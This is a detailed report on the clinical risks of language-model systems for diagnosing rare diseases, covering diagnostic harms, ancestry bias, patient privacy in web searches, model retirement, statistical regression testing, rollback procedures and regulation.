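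As of October 2026, nobody appears to have documented a case in which a hospital's language-model system led to a wrong rare-disease diagnosis that harmed a patient. This is weak reassurance, because few people have looked. RaDaR's trial used past cases, and the Boston team did not measure the effects of its false positives. The closest evidence comes from wrong genetic diagnoses made without a language model.

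### After a wrong diagnosis

*Genetic Evaluation of A Nation-Wide Dutch Pediatric DCM Cohort* covers children with dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and pumps weakly. Doctors changed the diagnosis of 20 children during the study. For five of them, the variant thought to have caused the illness turned out to be of uncertain significance, and the diagnosis changed from genetic to "idiopathic" (of unknown cause). Any tests that relatives had taken for those variants could no longer show who was at risk.

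A wrong label can also lead to the wrong treatment. *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects* describes an American lawsuit, *Williams* v. *Quest/Athena*, in which a mother claims that a misclassified variant led doctors to give a drug treatment. The case was still in progress when the paper appeared, so the paper is evidence only that the claim was made. *Congenital Long QT Syndrome*, a review of an inherited heart-rhythm disorder, warns that doctors who misread a heart tracing can give people implanted defibrillators and long-term medication they do not need.

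A wrong genetic diagnosis can harm a patient's relatives. Suppose a laboratory wrongly attributes a child's disease to a harmless variant she inherited from her father. Each of her siblings has a 50% chance of carrying the variant. Carriers may spend years having check-ups for a disease they are no more likely to get than their siblings, while non-carriers may stop having check-ups even though the true cause could still run in the family.

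A variant's classification matters most for relatives who feel well, because it may be the main reason to monitor them. *It Is Not Carved in Stone*, a study of childhood heart-muscle disease, included 36 people with a family history but no signs of illness, 11 of whom had an identified variant. When the researchers reassessed the study's 45 variants, 13 changed class, mostly from uncertain to likely benign.

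Reproductive decisions can depend even more heavily on the label. Lena's variant is new in her, so her geneticist would tell her parents that the chance of having another affected child is low, usually around 1%. If the variant is harmless and Lena has a recessive disease, for which each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, the chance is 25%. A prenatal test for Lena's variant would not help them, because the next child would almost certainly lack the variant whether or not the child had the disease.

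### Missed treatable diseases

When a model's list of possible diagnoses omits the right disease, it can harm the patient by leading the physician to stop looking or to test for the wrong diseases first. How severe the harm is depends mainly on whether the disease is treatable. For instance, one rare disease that causes seizures in infancy responds to vitamin B6. If an infant had this disease and her neurologist spent six months testing for others, she would have six months of avoidable seizures.

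These harms are hard to count because the record of a missed disease looks like the record of an ordinary difficult case. They usually come to light only when something catches the mistake. Michael Ames, a nurse practitioner at the Mayo Clinic, had never diagnosed amyloidosis before he treated the 77-year-old whose heart tracing suggested it. He said in a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima that the patient might have received treatment for something else without the program that analyzed the tracing. That program was not a language model, but a system that missed the disease would have left the team with its original suspicion of heart failure.

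Missing a diagnosis can harm families even when the disease is untreatable. For the family of Antony, the boy ThinkRare flagged at CHEO, the biggest benefit of a diagnosis was access to school resources they couldn't get before, the project's manager told Spichak.

### Long lists and needless tests

Suppose Lena's neurologist orders a separate test for each of the five diseases on a list, and each test gives a false positive in 5% of people who don't have the disease. Even if Lena has one of the five diseases, the chance of at least one false positive among the other four tests is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A false positive may lead to another appointment, and perhaps to a more invasive test.

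Genetic tests can also return variants of uncertain significance. *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels* (2026) cites studies in which such results caused patients significant distress and occasionally led to unnecessary surgery or intensified screening, particularly when clinicians outside genetics misunderstood them. That evidence comes from cancer testing, but a paediatrician who orders a gene panel because a disease was fourth on a model's list could misunderstand an uncertain result in much the same way.

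*Imprecision medicine* (2025), a study of 5,158 adult genetics patients at two American centres, found that the number of uncertain variants per pathogenic or likely pathogenic one varied more than 14-fold between reasons for testing. This is plausibly because tests find fewer true causes when the original suspicion is weak. If so, testing for each item on a long list of possible diagnoses would produce a growing number of uncertain results for each diagnosis made.

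### Which diseases the systems recognise least

A patient's risk of a wrong or missing suggestion depends a good deal on the disease. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* reports that DeepRare's Recall@1 ranged from 66% for kidney and urinary diseases to 31% for lung diseases, with 60% for endocrine cases and 49% for digestive ones. The developers describe the low figure for lung diseases as a limit on where the system applies. A chest physician would need to see that figure beside the list of suggested diagnoses, since a fluent explanation would not reveal it.

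How often researchers have written about a disease also matters. RaDaR's training set covers 5,877 diseases and leaves out nearly 2,000, though RaDaR may still recognise some of those from its original training on public text. Real case reports cover only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and synthetic cases raise the share to about 33%. Adding synthetic cases only partly closes the gap. When Chen and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, accuracy on these diseases improved by about 7 percentage points.

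The missing diseases account for far fewer patients than their number suggests. Blease and colleagues cite an estimate that about 350 rare diseases make up around 80% of diagnoses. A system could therefore work reasonably well for most patients while having almost no information about most diseases. But the patients it fails often have the diseases their doctors also know least about, so someone is least likely to catch the error in their cases.

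### Ancestry and uncertain variants

The filters that discard common variants work properly only if the reference databases contain enough people whose ancestry resembles the patient's. Otherwise a harmless variant that is common in the patient's population looks rare, and an expert has to review it.

*Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of variants experts had to review across ancestry groups, using data from 29,405 patients in Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project. The median was one variant per patient overall, but four in the East African group. After adjustment for family structure and other differences, the East African group had 2.77 times as many variants to review as the European group (95% interval 2.33 to 3.29). Only 32 of the East African group's 955 variants (3.4%) contributed to a diagnosis, compared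 with 9.3% of variants across all patients.

For example, the software suggested a variant in the gene *CHAMP1* as a possible cause of one patient's intellectual disability because the variant was absent from the reference database, gnomAD. In a separate British study, the variant appeared in 5 of the 228 copies of the gene in people of East African ancestry (2.2%), which is far too common for it to cause a severe disorder that begins in early life. Filters based on that study, which included only 114 East Africans, removed 24% of the group's variants without losing a diagnosis. Filters based on a newer version of gnomAD, which has data from more than 800,000 people but no separate East African group, removed only about 6%.

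Other studies also find that uncertain results are more common in patients of non-European ancestry. *Imprecision medicine* reports that the ratio of uncertain to pathogenic variants varied threefold with self-reported race. For cancer panels, *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels* cites studies in which Hispanic, African American and Asian patients were 1.5 to 2 times as likely as patients of European descent to receive an uncertain result.

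Patients with more uncertain variants do not necessarily receive fewer diagnoses. Tallman and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic yield between ancestry groups after adjustment, but caution that numbers were small for many conditions. They also cite a 2023 British study of developmental disorders in which patients of African ancestry received fewer diagnoses. *No association between genetic ancestry and exome sequencing-based diagnosis* (2026) found no reduction in yield for any non-European ancestry among newborns with inherited metabolic disorders. But patients whose diagnosis rested only on variants already in curated databases had slightly more European ancestry than the rest. A hospital that searches only for known pathogenic variants may therefore diagnose a slightly higher proportion of European patients than of others, even if a full analysis would show no such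 difference.

Tallman and colleagues suggest that careful manual review may explain the similar yields. If so, experts made up for the weak reference data by reading more. The same weak data could affect language models, since DeepRare uses Exomiser to remove common variants and the Boston packets listed each variant's rarity. A model that receives four candidates instead of one has more chances to write a convincing explanation for a harmless variant. A hospital that cut review to save time would then put patients from poorly represented populations at greater risk than others.

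### Rural records and language

There is much less evidence on rural patients. Alexandre White-Brown, ThinkRare's project manager, told Spichak that it would be "naive" to deny that data quality is worse for children who are not White or who come from rural areas. He added that the diversity of Canadian patients in the algorithm's data partly offsets this. He gave no figures, but the concern is reasonable, because a child who sees a visiting doctor twice a year has a shorter record for a program to analyze than one who lives near a children's hospital.

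It is also unclear how much the language of a record matters. RaDaR's recall was lower at the hospital in Singapore than at the three in mainland China, but the Singapore hospital treats women and children and its records were older, so language is only one possible explanation. Researchers could test the effect of language by translating records, having clinicians check the translations, and running RaDaR on both versions.

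### How a search can identify a patient

Removing a name from a record protects a patient only if the remaining details fit many people. With a rare disease, they often don't:

1. Suppose one child in 50,000 has Lena's full combination of findings. A region with 200,000 children then has about four.
2. About two of the four are girls, and adding a year of birth will usually leave only Lena.
3. Someone who already knows part of her story, perhaps from a fundraising page or a local newspaper, can connect the findings to her name.
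4. That person then learns everything else in the record, including results that also concern her parents.

Researchers who publish data on rare diseases try to avoid identifying individuals. Blease and colleagues withheld individual survey responses because a rare condition combined with age or country could reveal who had answered. Seven countries each had only one respondent. Tallman and colleagues hid any category with fewer than five people.

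A system that searches the web can disclose the same details in its queries. A search company that receives DeepRare's queries can see an unusual combination of findings, the time of the search, and an internet address that may belong to a particular hospital. Later queries about each candidate disease suggest which diagnoses the hospital is considering. This can happen without anyone stealing a record, and the physician may not know that the searches took place.

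DeepRare's developers recognised the danger and ran the cases from Xinhua and Hunan only on local models, without access to outside programming interfaces. This limited their comparisons at Xinhua to language models that they could run themselves. A local model is not a complete safeguard if it can still search the web, because its queries leave the hospital.

Hospitals have several ways to limit disclosure, each with its own cost:

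| Arrangement | What can still leave the hospital | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, no web search | Nothing through the model, if the hospital's computers are secure | The largest hosted models, and discoveries made since training |
| De-identified packet sent to a hosted model | Findings, age and variants, which may identify the patient | Names, dates, places and perhaps useful family details |
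| Search limited to local copies of medical sources | Nothing through searches | Recent web pages, and anything missing from the copies |
| Web search by disease name only | The diseases under consideration | Searches for other patients with the same unusual findings |

RaDaR's results suggest that a local model can be an adequate substitute, since at Peking Union it scored somewhat higher than DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times its size. The general and medical language models tested were all open, so the comparison doesn't show how much a hospital would lose by avoiding the newest commercial models.

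De-identifying a case can make it harder to diagnose, because the findings most likely to identify a patient are often the ones that point to the diagnosis. Removing Lena's most unusual finding, unlike removing her name, could make her case unsolvable. Reducing her letter to HPO terms would lose much of the clinical story and still leave the unusual combination of findings in place. Variants are no easier to disguise, since many occur in only one known person. A hospital should therefore treat a de-identified packet as confidential, with a contract that limits how long the provider keeps it and what it may do with it. If the hosted model can search the web, the hospital also has to control what the queries contain.

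For many hospitals, the best compromise is probably a local model with regularly updated copies of Orphanet, OMIM and the medical literature. When that fails, a specialist could write a web query by hand and decide which findings to reveal.

### When families bring a suggestion to the clinic

These safeguards do not apply when a family uses a public tool at home. Rachel Hinken, a mother in New York State, had long wondered why her son Oliver was so short and had been late to walk and talk. In 2025 she uploaded his photograph to Face2Gene, an app meant for health professionals that compares faces with those typical of genetic disorders. It suggested a type of trichorhinophalangeal syndrome, which can cause bone and joint problems. According to To Vima, genetic testing and clinical consultations confirmed the diagnosis in Oliver, who was about ten, and found the same condition in his mother.

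Chatbots have also prompted diagnoses. KIOS's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) recounts how Bethany Crystal described red spots on her legs to ChatGPT and got a response urging immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder that lowers the platelet count. She believes she might not otherwise have reached the emergency room in time. Such stories show that these tools can help, but people who followed a wrong suggestion for six months are less likely to appear in the news.

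Between November 2025 and January 2026, Blease and colleagues surveyed 115 patients and parents from the United States and elsewhere through rare-disease organisations. Sixty-three had used a generative AI tool in connection with a rare disease, and 28 had used one to suggest possible diagnoses. Eleven reported that a tool had contributed to a formal diagnosis, and four of them described the contribution as critical. Only 22 respondents had received their diagnosis since 2023, when such tools became widely available. If all 11 were among those 22, AI contributed to half of the respondents' diagnoses since 2023. However, the sample was small, and most respondents had university degrees and belonged to organisations that keep them informed.

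Seven survey respondents reported harm or another negative outcome. They were 6% of all respondents, or 11% of the 63 users if only users could have been harmed. Their accounts were not checked against medical records. In their comments, respondents described invented references and wrong information about a therapy. One parent noticed a mistake that few parents could have spotted. A tool had misread a genetic report, confusing a frameshift variant, which shifts how the cell reads the rest of a gene, with a nonsense variant, which inserts an early stop.

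Blease and colleagues report that 78% of respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician, but that figure includes people who had never used the tools. By subtraction, about 40 of the 63 users (63%) had not discussed the information with a clinician. Of the 23 respondents who had, 14 found the clinician supportive and 9 found the clinician sceptical. Clinicians cannot correct mistakes in information that users do not share with them. Many users instead checked one AI tool against another, but the second tool may repeat the first one's error.

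Families often turn to these tools because they can't get enough of an expert's time. *Evaluating the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Support Genetic Counseling* (2025) reports that "five-minute consultations" in South Korea make it nearly impossible to take a thorough family history. One parent in the American survey valued AI for "asking a million questions the doctors don't have time for." But families then have to judge the answers. Danielle Carnival, who heads the Undiagnosed Diseases Network Foundation, told the Wall Street Journal that "we put too much responsibility on the families to quickly become experts."

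Specialists also take on more work, though how much is unknown. The consulting firm ZS helped build a screening tool for myasthenia gravis, a rare disease that weakens the muscles, and about 20 of 140 users later reported a diagnosis. If every user had gone to a neurologist, neurologists would have seen seven people for each diagnosis. That is a good yield for a rare disease, but the users may already have had strong reasons to suspect they had it. A general chatbot that suggests rare diseases to worried people with common symptoms would probably send specialists many more patients for each diagnosis. ZS builds such tools for drug companies, which have an interest in finding patients who might use their products.

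A clinic could reduce this work by asking families to bring both the tool's answer and what they typed or uploaded to get it. The clinician could see whether the tool had left out a test result or relied on a symptom that the child never had. The clinician should form an opinion from the record before reading the suggestion, for the same reason that reviewers should work separately. If the suggestion is wrong, the family needs to know which finding or test counts against it. Otherwise, they may reasonably take it to another clinic and start again.

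## Detecting a faulty version and rolling it back

Explaining to a family why a suggestion is wrong deals with only one case. If the suggestion came from the hospital's own system, other patients may have received lists with the same fault. The hospital then has to work out when the fault began, whom it affected and what to use in the meantime, which requires knowing what produced each list.

### What to save with each result

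The name of the language model is not enough to reproduce a result. In a system like DeepRare, all of the following can change the list:

| Part | What to save | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | The weights, or the provider's dated version name, and the settings | The provider updates or retires a model |
| Prompts | The full text of each | A developer rewords one |
| Web search | The queries, the search engine and the text of every page returned | Pages appear, change or vanish |
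| Case bank | A dated copy | Someone adds or corrects patients |
| HPO and disease catalogues | Release numbers | Curators merge, split or rename entries |
| Variant databases | Dated copies of ClinVar and gnomAD | Laboratories reclassify variants |
| Other tools, such as Exomiser | Versions of the program and its data | Updates and outages |
| Thresholds | Every cut-off value | A small adjustment drops or restores findings |
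| The case | The record and HPO terms as entered, with the clinician's edits | Staff add new results |

A complete inventory would be longer, since DeepRare has more than 40 specialised tools according to *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*. When RaDaR's developers tested DeepRare three months after that paper came out, they could no longer assemble the whole system it describes.

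A change in medical vocabulary can break an unchanged system. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the fifth edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which created the category of autism spectrum disorders. Models that read clinical text or diagnostic codes then needed updating. If a new HPO release reworded a term, its similarity to a phrase in Lena's letter might fall from 0.81 to 0.79, just below the threshold, and DeepRare would drop the finding.

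An identical setup can give different lists of diagnoses on different runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A hospital should therefore run the same version on the same cases several times to learn how much its answers vary.

### Why restoring the model is not enough

Suppose a new web page wrongly presents a common finding as typical of one rare disease, and DeepRare starts to suggest that disease too often. Reinstating last month's model doesn't help, because the old model reads the same page and makes the same mistake. DeepRare also switches to another search engine when the first one fails, so a short outage can change the evidence behind its suggestions.

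A hospital that has saved the pages can run its test cases in two ways, once with the saved pages and once with the live web. Here is an invented result for top-5 recall:

| | Saved pages | Live web |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 60% |
| New version | 69% | 60% |

Both versions do worse on the live web, so the fault is in what they retrieve, and going back to the old software would not help. The hospital would have to find and block the bad pages, or temporarily search only its saved copies. If the new version had scored 60% in both columns and the old version 70%, a rollback would be the right response. Each live run sends the same patients' findings to a search company again, which is a reason to use published cases for the live half of the test.

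A serious fault may be more likely to occur in the steps around the language model than in the model itself. In DeepRare's published tests, those steps affected average scores more than the choice of model did, so a broken case search could do as much damage as a bad model.

Restoring everything to an earlier date also restores an old copy of ClinVar, which would bring back the discredited classification of any variant that a laboratory has since downgraded. It is usually safer to restore only the software and keep the current variant data, unless the data are at fault. The old software may be untested with the newer data, so the hospital should run its test cases on the combination before anyone relies on it.

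### When a provider retires the model

o3 Deep Research, the model in the Boston Children's study, is no longer available directly from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the model's retirement on 22 April 2026 and shut it down on 23 July. The Boston study appeared on 18 June, so other hospitals had five weeks to repeat it with the same model from the same source. The page recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute.

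The o3 Deep Research model may remain available elsewhere for a few more months. In June, Microsoft's retirement schedule listed it on the Azure cloud service until 26 December 2026, with no replacement named. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Without either option, a hospital cannot roll back to this model.

The Boston results do not automatically apply to the substitute, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the team developed its prompts with o3. GPT-5.6 Sol might do better, but it needs testing. The two models also differ in the information they can use without searching. OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024 for o3 Deep Research, so that model could find later discoveries only by searching.

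OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its general models and three months for specialised ones such as o3 Deep Research. It may give only two weeks for preview models, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Three months is enough to test a replacement on old cases, but not on new patients whose diagnoses take a year.

Microsoft explains that when a model is no longer available on Azure, every request to it returns an error. The error is inconvenient but obvious. A program that responds by switching to another model is more dangerous, because physicians would keep receiving lists from a system nobody had validated.

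A vendor can withdraw stored prompts and tests as well as models. OpenAI plans to shut down its stored prompts and its Evals testing platform on 30 November 2026, and existing tests become read-only a month earlier. A hospital that keeps its only copies with OpenAI should move them now.

The model that grades the answers can also be retired. The developers of DeepRare and RaDaR both used GPT-4o as a grader. Microsoft's June schedule listed all three of its GPT-4o versions for retirement on 1 October 2026, and OpenAI lists the May 2024 version for shutdown on 23 October. If a hospital grades last year's answers with GPT-4o and this year's with another model, it can't tell a change in the system from a change in the grader. It should save the answers themselves, so that one grader can score both years.

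A hospital avoids most of these problems if it runs a model from weights stored on its own computers. Microsoft scheduled one hosted version of DeepSeek-V3 for retirement in July 2026, but the retirement does not affect local copies. RaDaR is small enough for a hospital to store every version it has used.

### How many cases it takes to detect a fault

Suppose an update cuts top-5 recall from 70% to 60%. The obvious way to find out is to compare patients seen before the update with patients seen after it. With recall *p*₁ before and *p*₂ after, the usual formula is:

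Confirmed cases per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 353 confirmed cases per version.

The alternative is to replay a frozen case set, a fixed set of solved cases that developers have never used, through both versions. Let *b* be the share of cases that only the old version gets right and *c* the share that only the new version gets right. Then:

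Cases = [1.96√(*b* + *c*) + 0.84√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)²

If the update loses 12% of the cases and gains 2%, recall falls by the same 10 points, but 108 cases are enough to detect it. Both versions face the same patients, so differences in how hard the patients are to diagnose cancel out. The advantage shrinks when the versions disagree more often:

| Recall | Lost (*b*) | Gained (*c*) | Replayed cases | New patients per version |
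|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 12% | 2% | 108 | 353 |
| 70% to 60% | 20% | 10% | 233 | 353 |
| 70% to 65% | 7% | 2% | 280 | About 1,370 |

The difference in time is even greater. Suppose a hospital uses the system on 20 patients a week and confirms three rare diseases among them. Collecting 353 confirmed cases on the new version would take more than two years, and by then about 2,350 patients would have received its lists. At DeepRare's 5 to 10 minutes per case, the hospital can run 108 cases through both versions in 18 to 36 hours, before using the new version on any patient.

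Recall measured on new patients is also an overestimate. Doctors are more likely to confirm a disease that was on the system's list, because they looked for it, while a disease that a faulty version missed may stay undiagnosed and never be counted as a miss.

Random variation between runs raises the number of cases needed for a replay. If it added four percentage points to both the losses and the gains in the first row, the number would rise from 108 to about 170. Frequent replays also produce false alarms. A hospital that tested every week at the 5% level would see a "significant" change two or three times a year in a system that had not changed, and about half of those would look like a fall in performance. A second replay would rule out most of them.

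An average can't reveal a fault that affects only one disease. To catch such faults, a hospital could keep a short list of urgent, treatable diseases, with a few solved cases of each, and run every case several times on both the old and new versions. If the old version finds the diagnosis in five runs out of five and the new one never does, an expert should investigate before release, whatever the overall recall.

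The test cases must also be new to the developers. Boston's 123 solved cases would be a large enough set for the first row of the table, but the team used them to develop its prompts, so a replay on them would favour the version with those prompts over any replacement.

### What a frozen case set misses

Replaying a frozen set can only show whether a new version still does what the old one did. At the current rate of discovery, a three-year-old set lacks roughly 800 newly described genetic diseases. A new version could pass the replay perfectly without ever suggesting any of them.

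Patients and records change as well. A hospital might take over rural clinics that write shorter letters, or its software supplier might issue a new letter template that puts the family history where the system doesn't read it. The replay still gives good results because it uses the old letters. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to watch for such changes in technology, patients and behaviour. One of their examples is a routine update to a records system that changes the definition of a variable a model depends on.

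The set also becomes less reliable over time. If doctors publish one of its cases, a system that searches the web may find the diagnosis in the report. Some of the reference diagnoses will turn out to be wrong as laboratories reclassify variants. The hospital should correct them, give the corrected set a new version number and rescore the saved lists so that old and new scores are based on the same answers.

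A second set of recently solved cases would help, even if it is too small for a statistical test. If the system misses the diagnosis in nine of 15 cases, specialists can read those nine and see whether they have something in common.

Hospitals can also monitor measures that don't depend on a confirmed diagnosis. In DeepRare, these might include the share of findings it drops, the number of searches that fail, and how often it ranks each disease first. Suppose the share of letters from which it drops at least one finding rises from 20% to 35%. By the first formula, about 135 letters before the change and 135 after it are enough to detect the rise, which would take the same hospital about seven weeks.

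Physicians' overrides are a weaker signal. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to note when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgement, but a paediatrician who has never seen a disease may have no judgement to compare. A fall in overrides could mean that the system has improved or that physicians have stopped checking. But a sudden rise is worth investigating, because physicians who tend to accept suggestions must have had some reason to start rejecting them.

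### The sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off

The clearest documented case of a hospital withdrawing a clinical AI tool comes from general care. In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's AI committee shut off alerts from a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, had developed the model. Nurses had reported that there were too many alerts, and the committee acted three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived.

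Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the model's alerts at Michigan and other hospitals. They lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case:

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
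| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The daily number of alerts hardly changed in the first two weeks because patient numbers were falling, but the share of patients with an alert was already rising. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have noticed the change about a week later than one that tracked the share.

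It is less clear whether the model was wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a change in the patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. Michigan's committee did not wait to find out. That was reasonable, because nurses had too many alerts to answer and the hospital had designed its response to them for bacterial infections.

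No hospital is known to have withdrawn or reverted a language-model system for rare diseases because of a fault. This is weak evidence that such systems are reliable, because few hospitals use them routinely and a fault would be much harder to notice than the one in Michigan's sepsis model. Nurses noticed that fault because the model interrupted them more often, but a faulty version of DeepRare would still return five plausible diagnoses.

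### A rollback procedure

Evidence supports only some of the steps in a sensible procedure. The rest are engineering practice, meaning they have worked for other software or follow from common sense.

| Step | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error | One case of harm, or a near miss, leads to a review the same day | Engineering practice |
| Failed replay | A confirmed fall in recall, or the repeated loss of an urgent disease, blocks or reverses the update | Statistics for the number of cases; judgement for the limits |
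| More overrides or complaints | A marked rise leads to an immediate replay | One case in general care (Michigan) |
| Stop | A named clinician can switch the system off at any hour | The same case |
| Fallback | The last validated version, or work without the system | Trial evidence on the cost of working without it |
| Search for patients | Staff trace everyone who received a list from the faulty version | Engineering practice |
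| Restart | A committee agrees after a replay and a silent run | Expert advice and engineering practice |

The hospital should be able to stop the system without the vendor's consent. A vendor may want proof of a fault before it agrees to a shutdown, and for a rare disease that proof could take years. Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly. To do so, the hospital needs a contract that permits a shutdown and a switch that its own staff control. It should also rehearse the shutdown, since an untested procedure may fail when it is needed.

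Any physician can ignore a list for one patient, but stopping the system for everyone is a bigger step because working without it also has risks. The estimates made earlier from RaDaR's trial suggest that physicians would do better with the system than with an internet search unless more than 60% of its lists were wrong. A version whose recall had slipped from 67% to 57% would be well short of that point. The hospital should replace it with the earlier version, but a complete shutdown could lead to more missed diagnoses than the fault.

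A complete shutdown is better than a rollback when the fault is dangerous or its extent is unknown, for example if the system has started attaching results to the wrong patient. It also makes sense when no earlier version is available. Staff then need to know what to use instead, such as Exomiser for patients with genetic data and a telephone number for a specialist centre.

To find affected patients, staff use the logs to identify every patient for whom the faulty version produced output. They then run the same inputs through a sound version and compare the two lists of possible diagnoses. They first review patients whose lists differ, starting with those who might have an urgent, treatable disease or who are waiting for an invasive test. The search must include patients who have no diagnosis, since the faulty version may have left out the right disease.

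The difficulty of reviewing affected patients' records depends mostly on how long the fault lasted. At 20 patients a week, a fault found after a month affects about 80 people, and two specialists could reasonably read that many records.

One person may stop the system on a suspicion, but restarting it should require a group to agree that the cause is known, that the repaired version passes the replay and that the review of patients is under way. The tests should include the failed case from then on. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently before hospitals introduce it in a new setting, and the same precaution suits a repaired version. A silent run of a few weeks would reveal technical failures and odd lists, but it would be too short to measure recall.

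### American and European rules on changes and suspension

In the United States, the FDA can authorise a device together with a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the update procedures should also cover monitoring triggers, update frequency and rollback plans.

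Under the December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer deviates from the authorised plan if it does not or cannot follow it, for example by failing to meet the preset performance criteria. A deviation would generally make it illegal to sell the device. A significant change outside the plan probably requires a new application.

This is a problem for any device built on a hosted model. A manufacturer that used o3 Deep Research would have needed a plan that covered replacing the model and specified how well the replacement must perform. Without one, it would have had three months to choose a new model, test it, apply to the FDA and wait for an answer. A manufacturer would also be wise to cover rollback in the plan, so that nobody has to debate during an emergency whether returning to the earlier version is itself a change.

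These rules bind manufacturers, and they apply only to software that meets the definition of a device. Software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms alone may not meet it. The 2024 edition recommends labelling that describes what has changed, how the device now performs and how users will learn of later changes, for instance from a version history. A hospital can ask for the same information in a contract, whether or not the product is a device.

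Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require hospitals to monitor the high-risk AI systems they use. If a hospital has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately. For AI in medical devices, these duties begin in August 2028.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for rare diseases, where a wrong suggestion may go unnoticed for years. A hospital that had already deleted its logs could no longer find the other patients assessed with the same faulty version, so it should keep the logs for as long as it keeps the medical record.

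The EU's medical-device regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm. The definition of a serious incident includes harm that a device causes indirectly, which matters here because a ranked list can harm a patient only through what someone does, or fails to do, after reading it.

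### Withdrawing a diagnosis

A rollback protects later patients but doesn't change earlier diagnoses. If the faulty version led Lena's doctors to the wrong disease, her record will still name that disease after the hospital restores the old software. Correcting the record is a clinical task, and it may be necessary even when the software made no error, for example if a laboratory has reclassified the variant.

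The hospital should first have experts review the diagnoses that the faulty version influenced. It shouldn't withdraw them all, because a faulty version can still make correct suggestions, and later tests may have confirmed them. Two reviewers should reclassify the variant without seeing the system's explanation, and a clinician who knows the patient should judge whether the variant explains the patient's illness. They may uphold the diagnosis, reject it or find the evidence too weak to decide. If the evidence is too weak, the family needs to know that the diagnosis has become uncertain, because they may be basing decisions on it.

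Genetics services already face the question of recontacting patients when a variant is reclassified. The European Society of Human Genetics' 2019 recommendations describe recontact as desirable, where possible, when new information is clinically significant, and as a responsibility shared by clinicians, laboratories and patients. Sharing responsibility suits slow changes in scientific knowledge, which no single party controls, but it suits a software fault less well because the hospital chose the system and has the list of people affected. After such a fault, the hospital should contact families without waiting for them to ask.

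When to tell the family depends on what they might do next. If Lena's mother is pregnant, the geneticist should call before the review is complete, because the risk to the baby may be far higher than the parents were told. If Lena takes a drug because of the diagnosis, her neurologist has to decide separately whether to continue it, since it may be controlling her seizures whatever their cause. If nothing urgent depends on the answer, one conversation after the review is probably better for the family than several weeks of doubt.

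Relatives may also have acted on the result. Those who stopped having check-ups are the most urgent to reach. Clinics often lack these relatives' contact details or permission to use them, but can give the family a letter to pass on with the name of the variant, what has changed and whom to call.

The diagnosis will also have spread to other records. The laboratory has to amend its report and, if it submitted the variant to ClinVar, its entry there. The hospital has to inform the family doctor, other hospitals and any patient registry. The old diagnosis should stay visible, marked as withdrawn with the date and reason, so that later doctors can understand why Lena received a certain treatment. Her school may have granted support based on the diagnosis, so her parents may need a letter explaining that her needs haven't changed.

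The hospital should also check its own software for Lena's incorrect diagnosis. If her record is in the case bank, the system would present it to another child's doctors as a "similar case". If it is in the frozen set, a version would lose marks for giving the right answer. Once the hospital has corrected those entries, it should put Lena back on the list for reanalysis, because her disease is unknown again.
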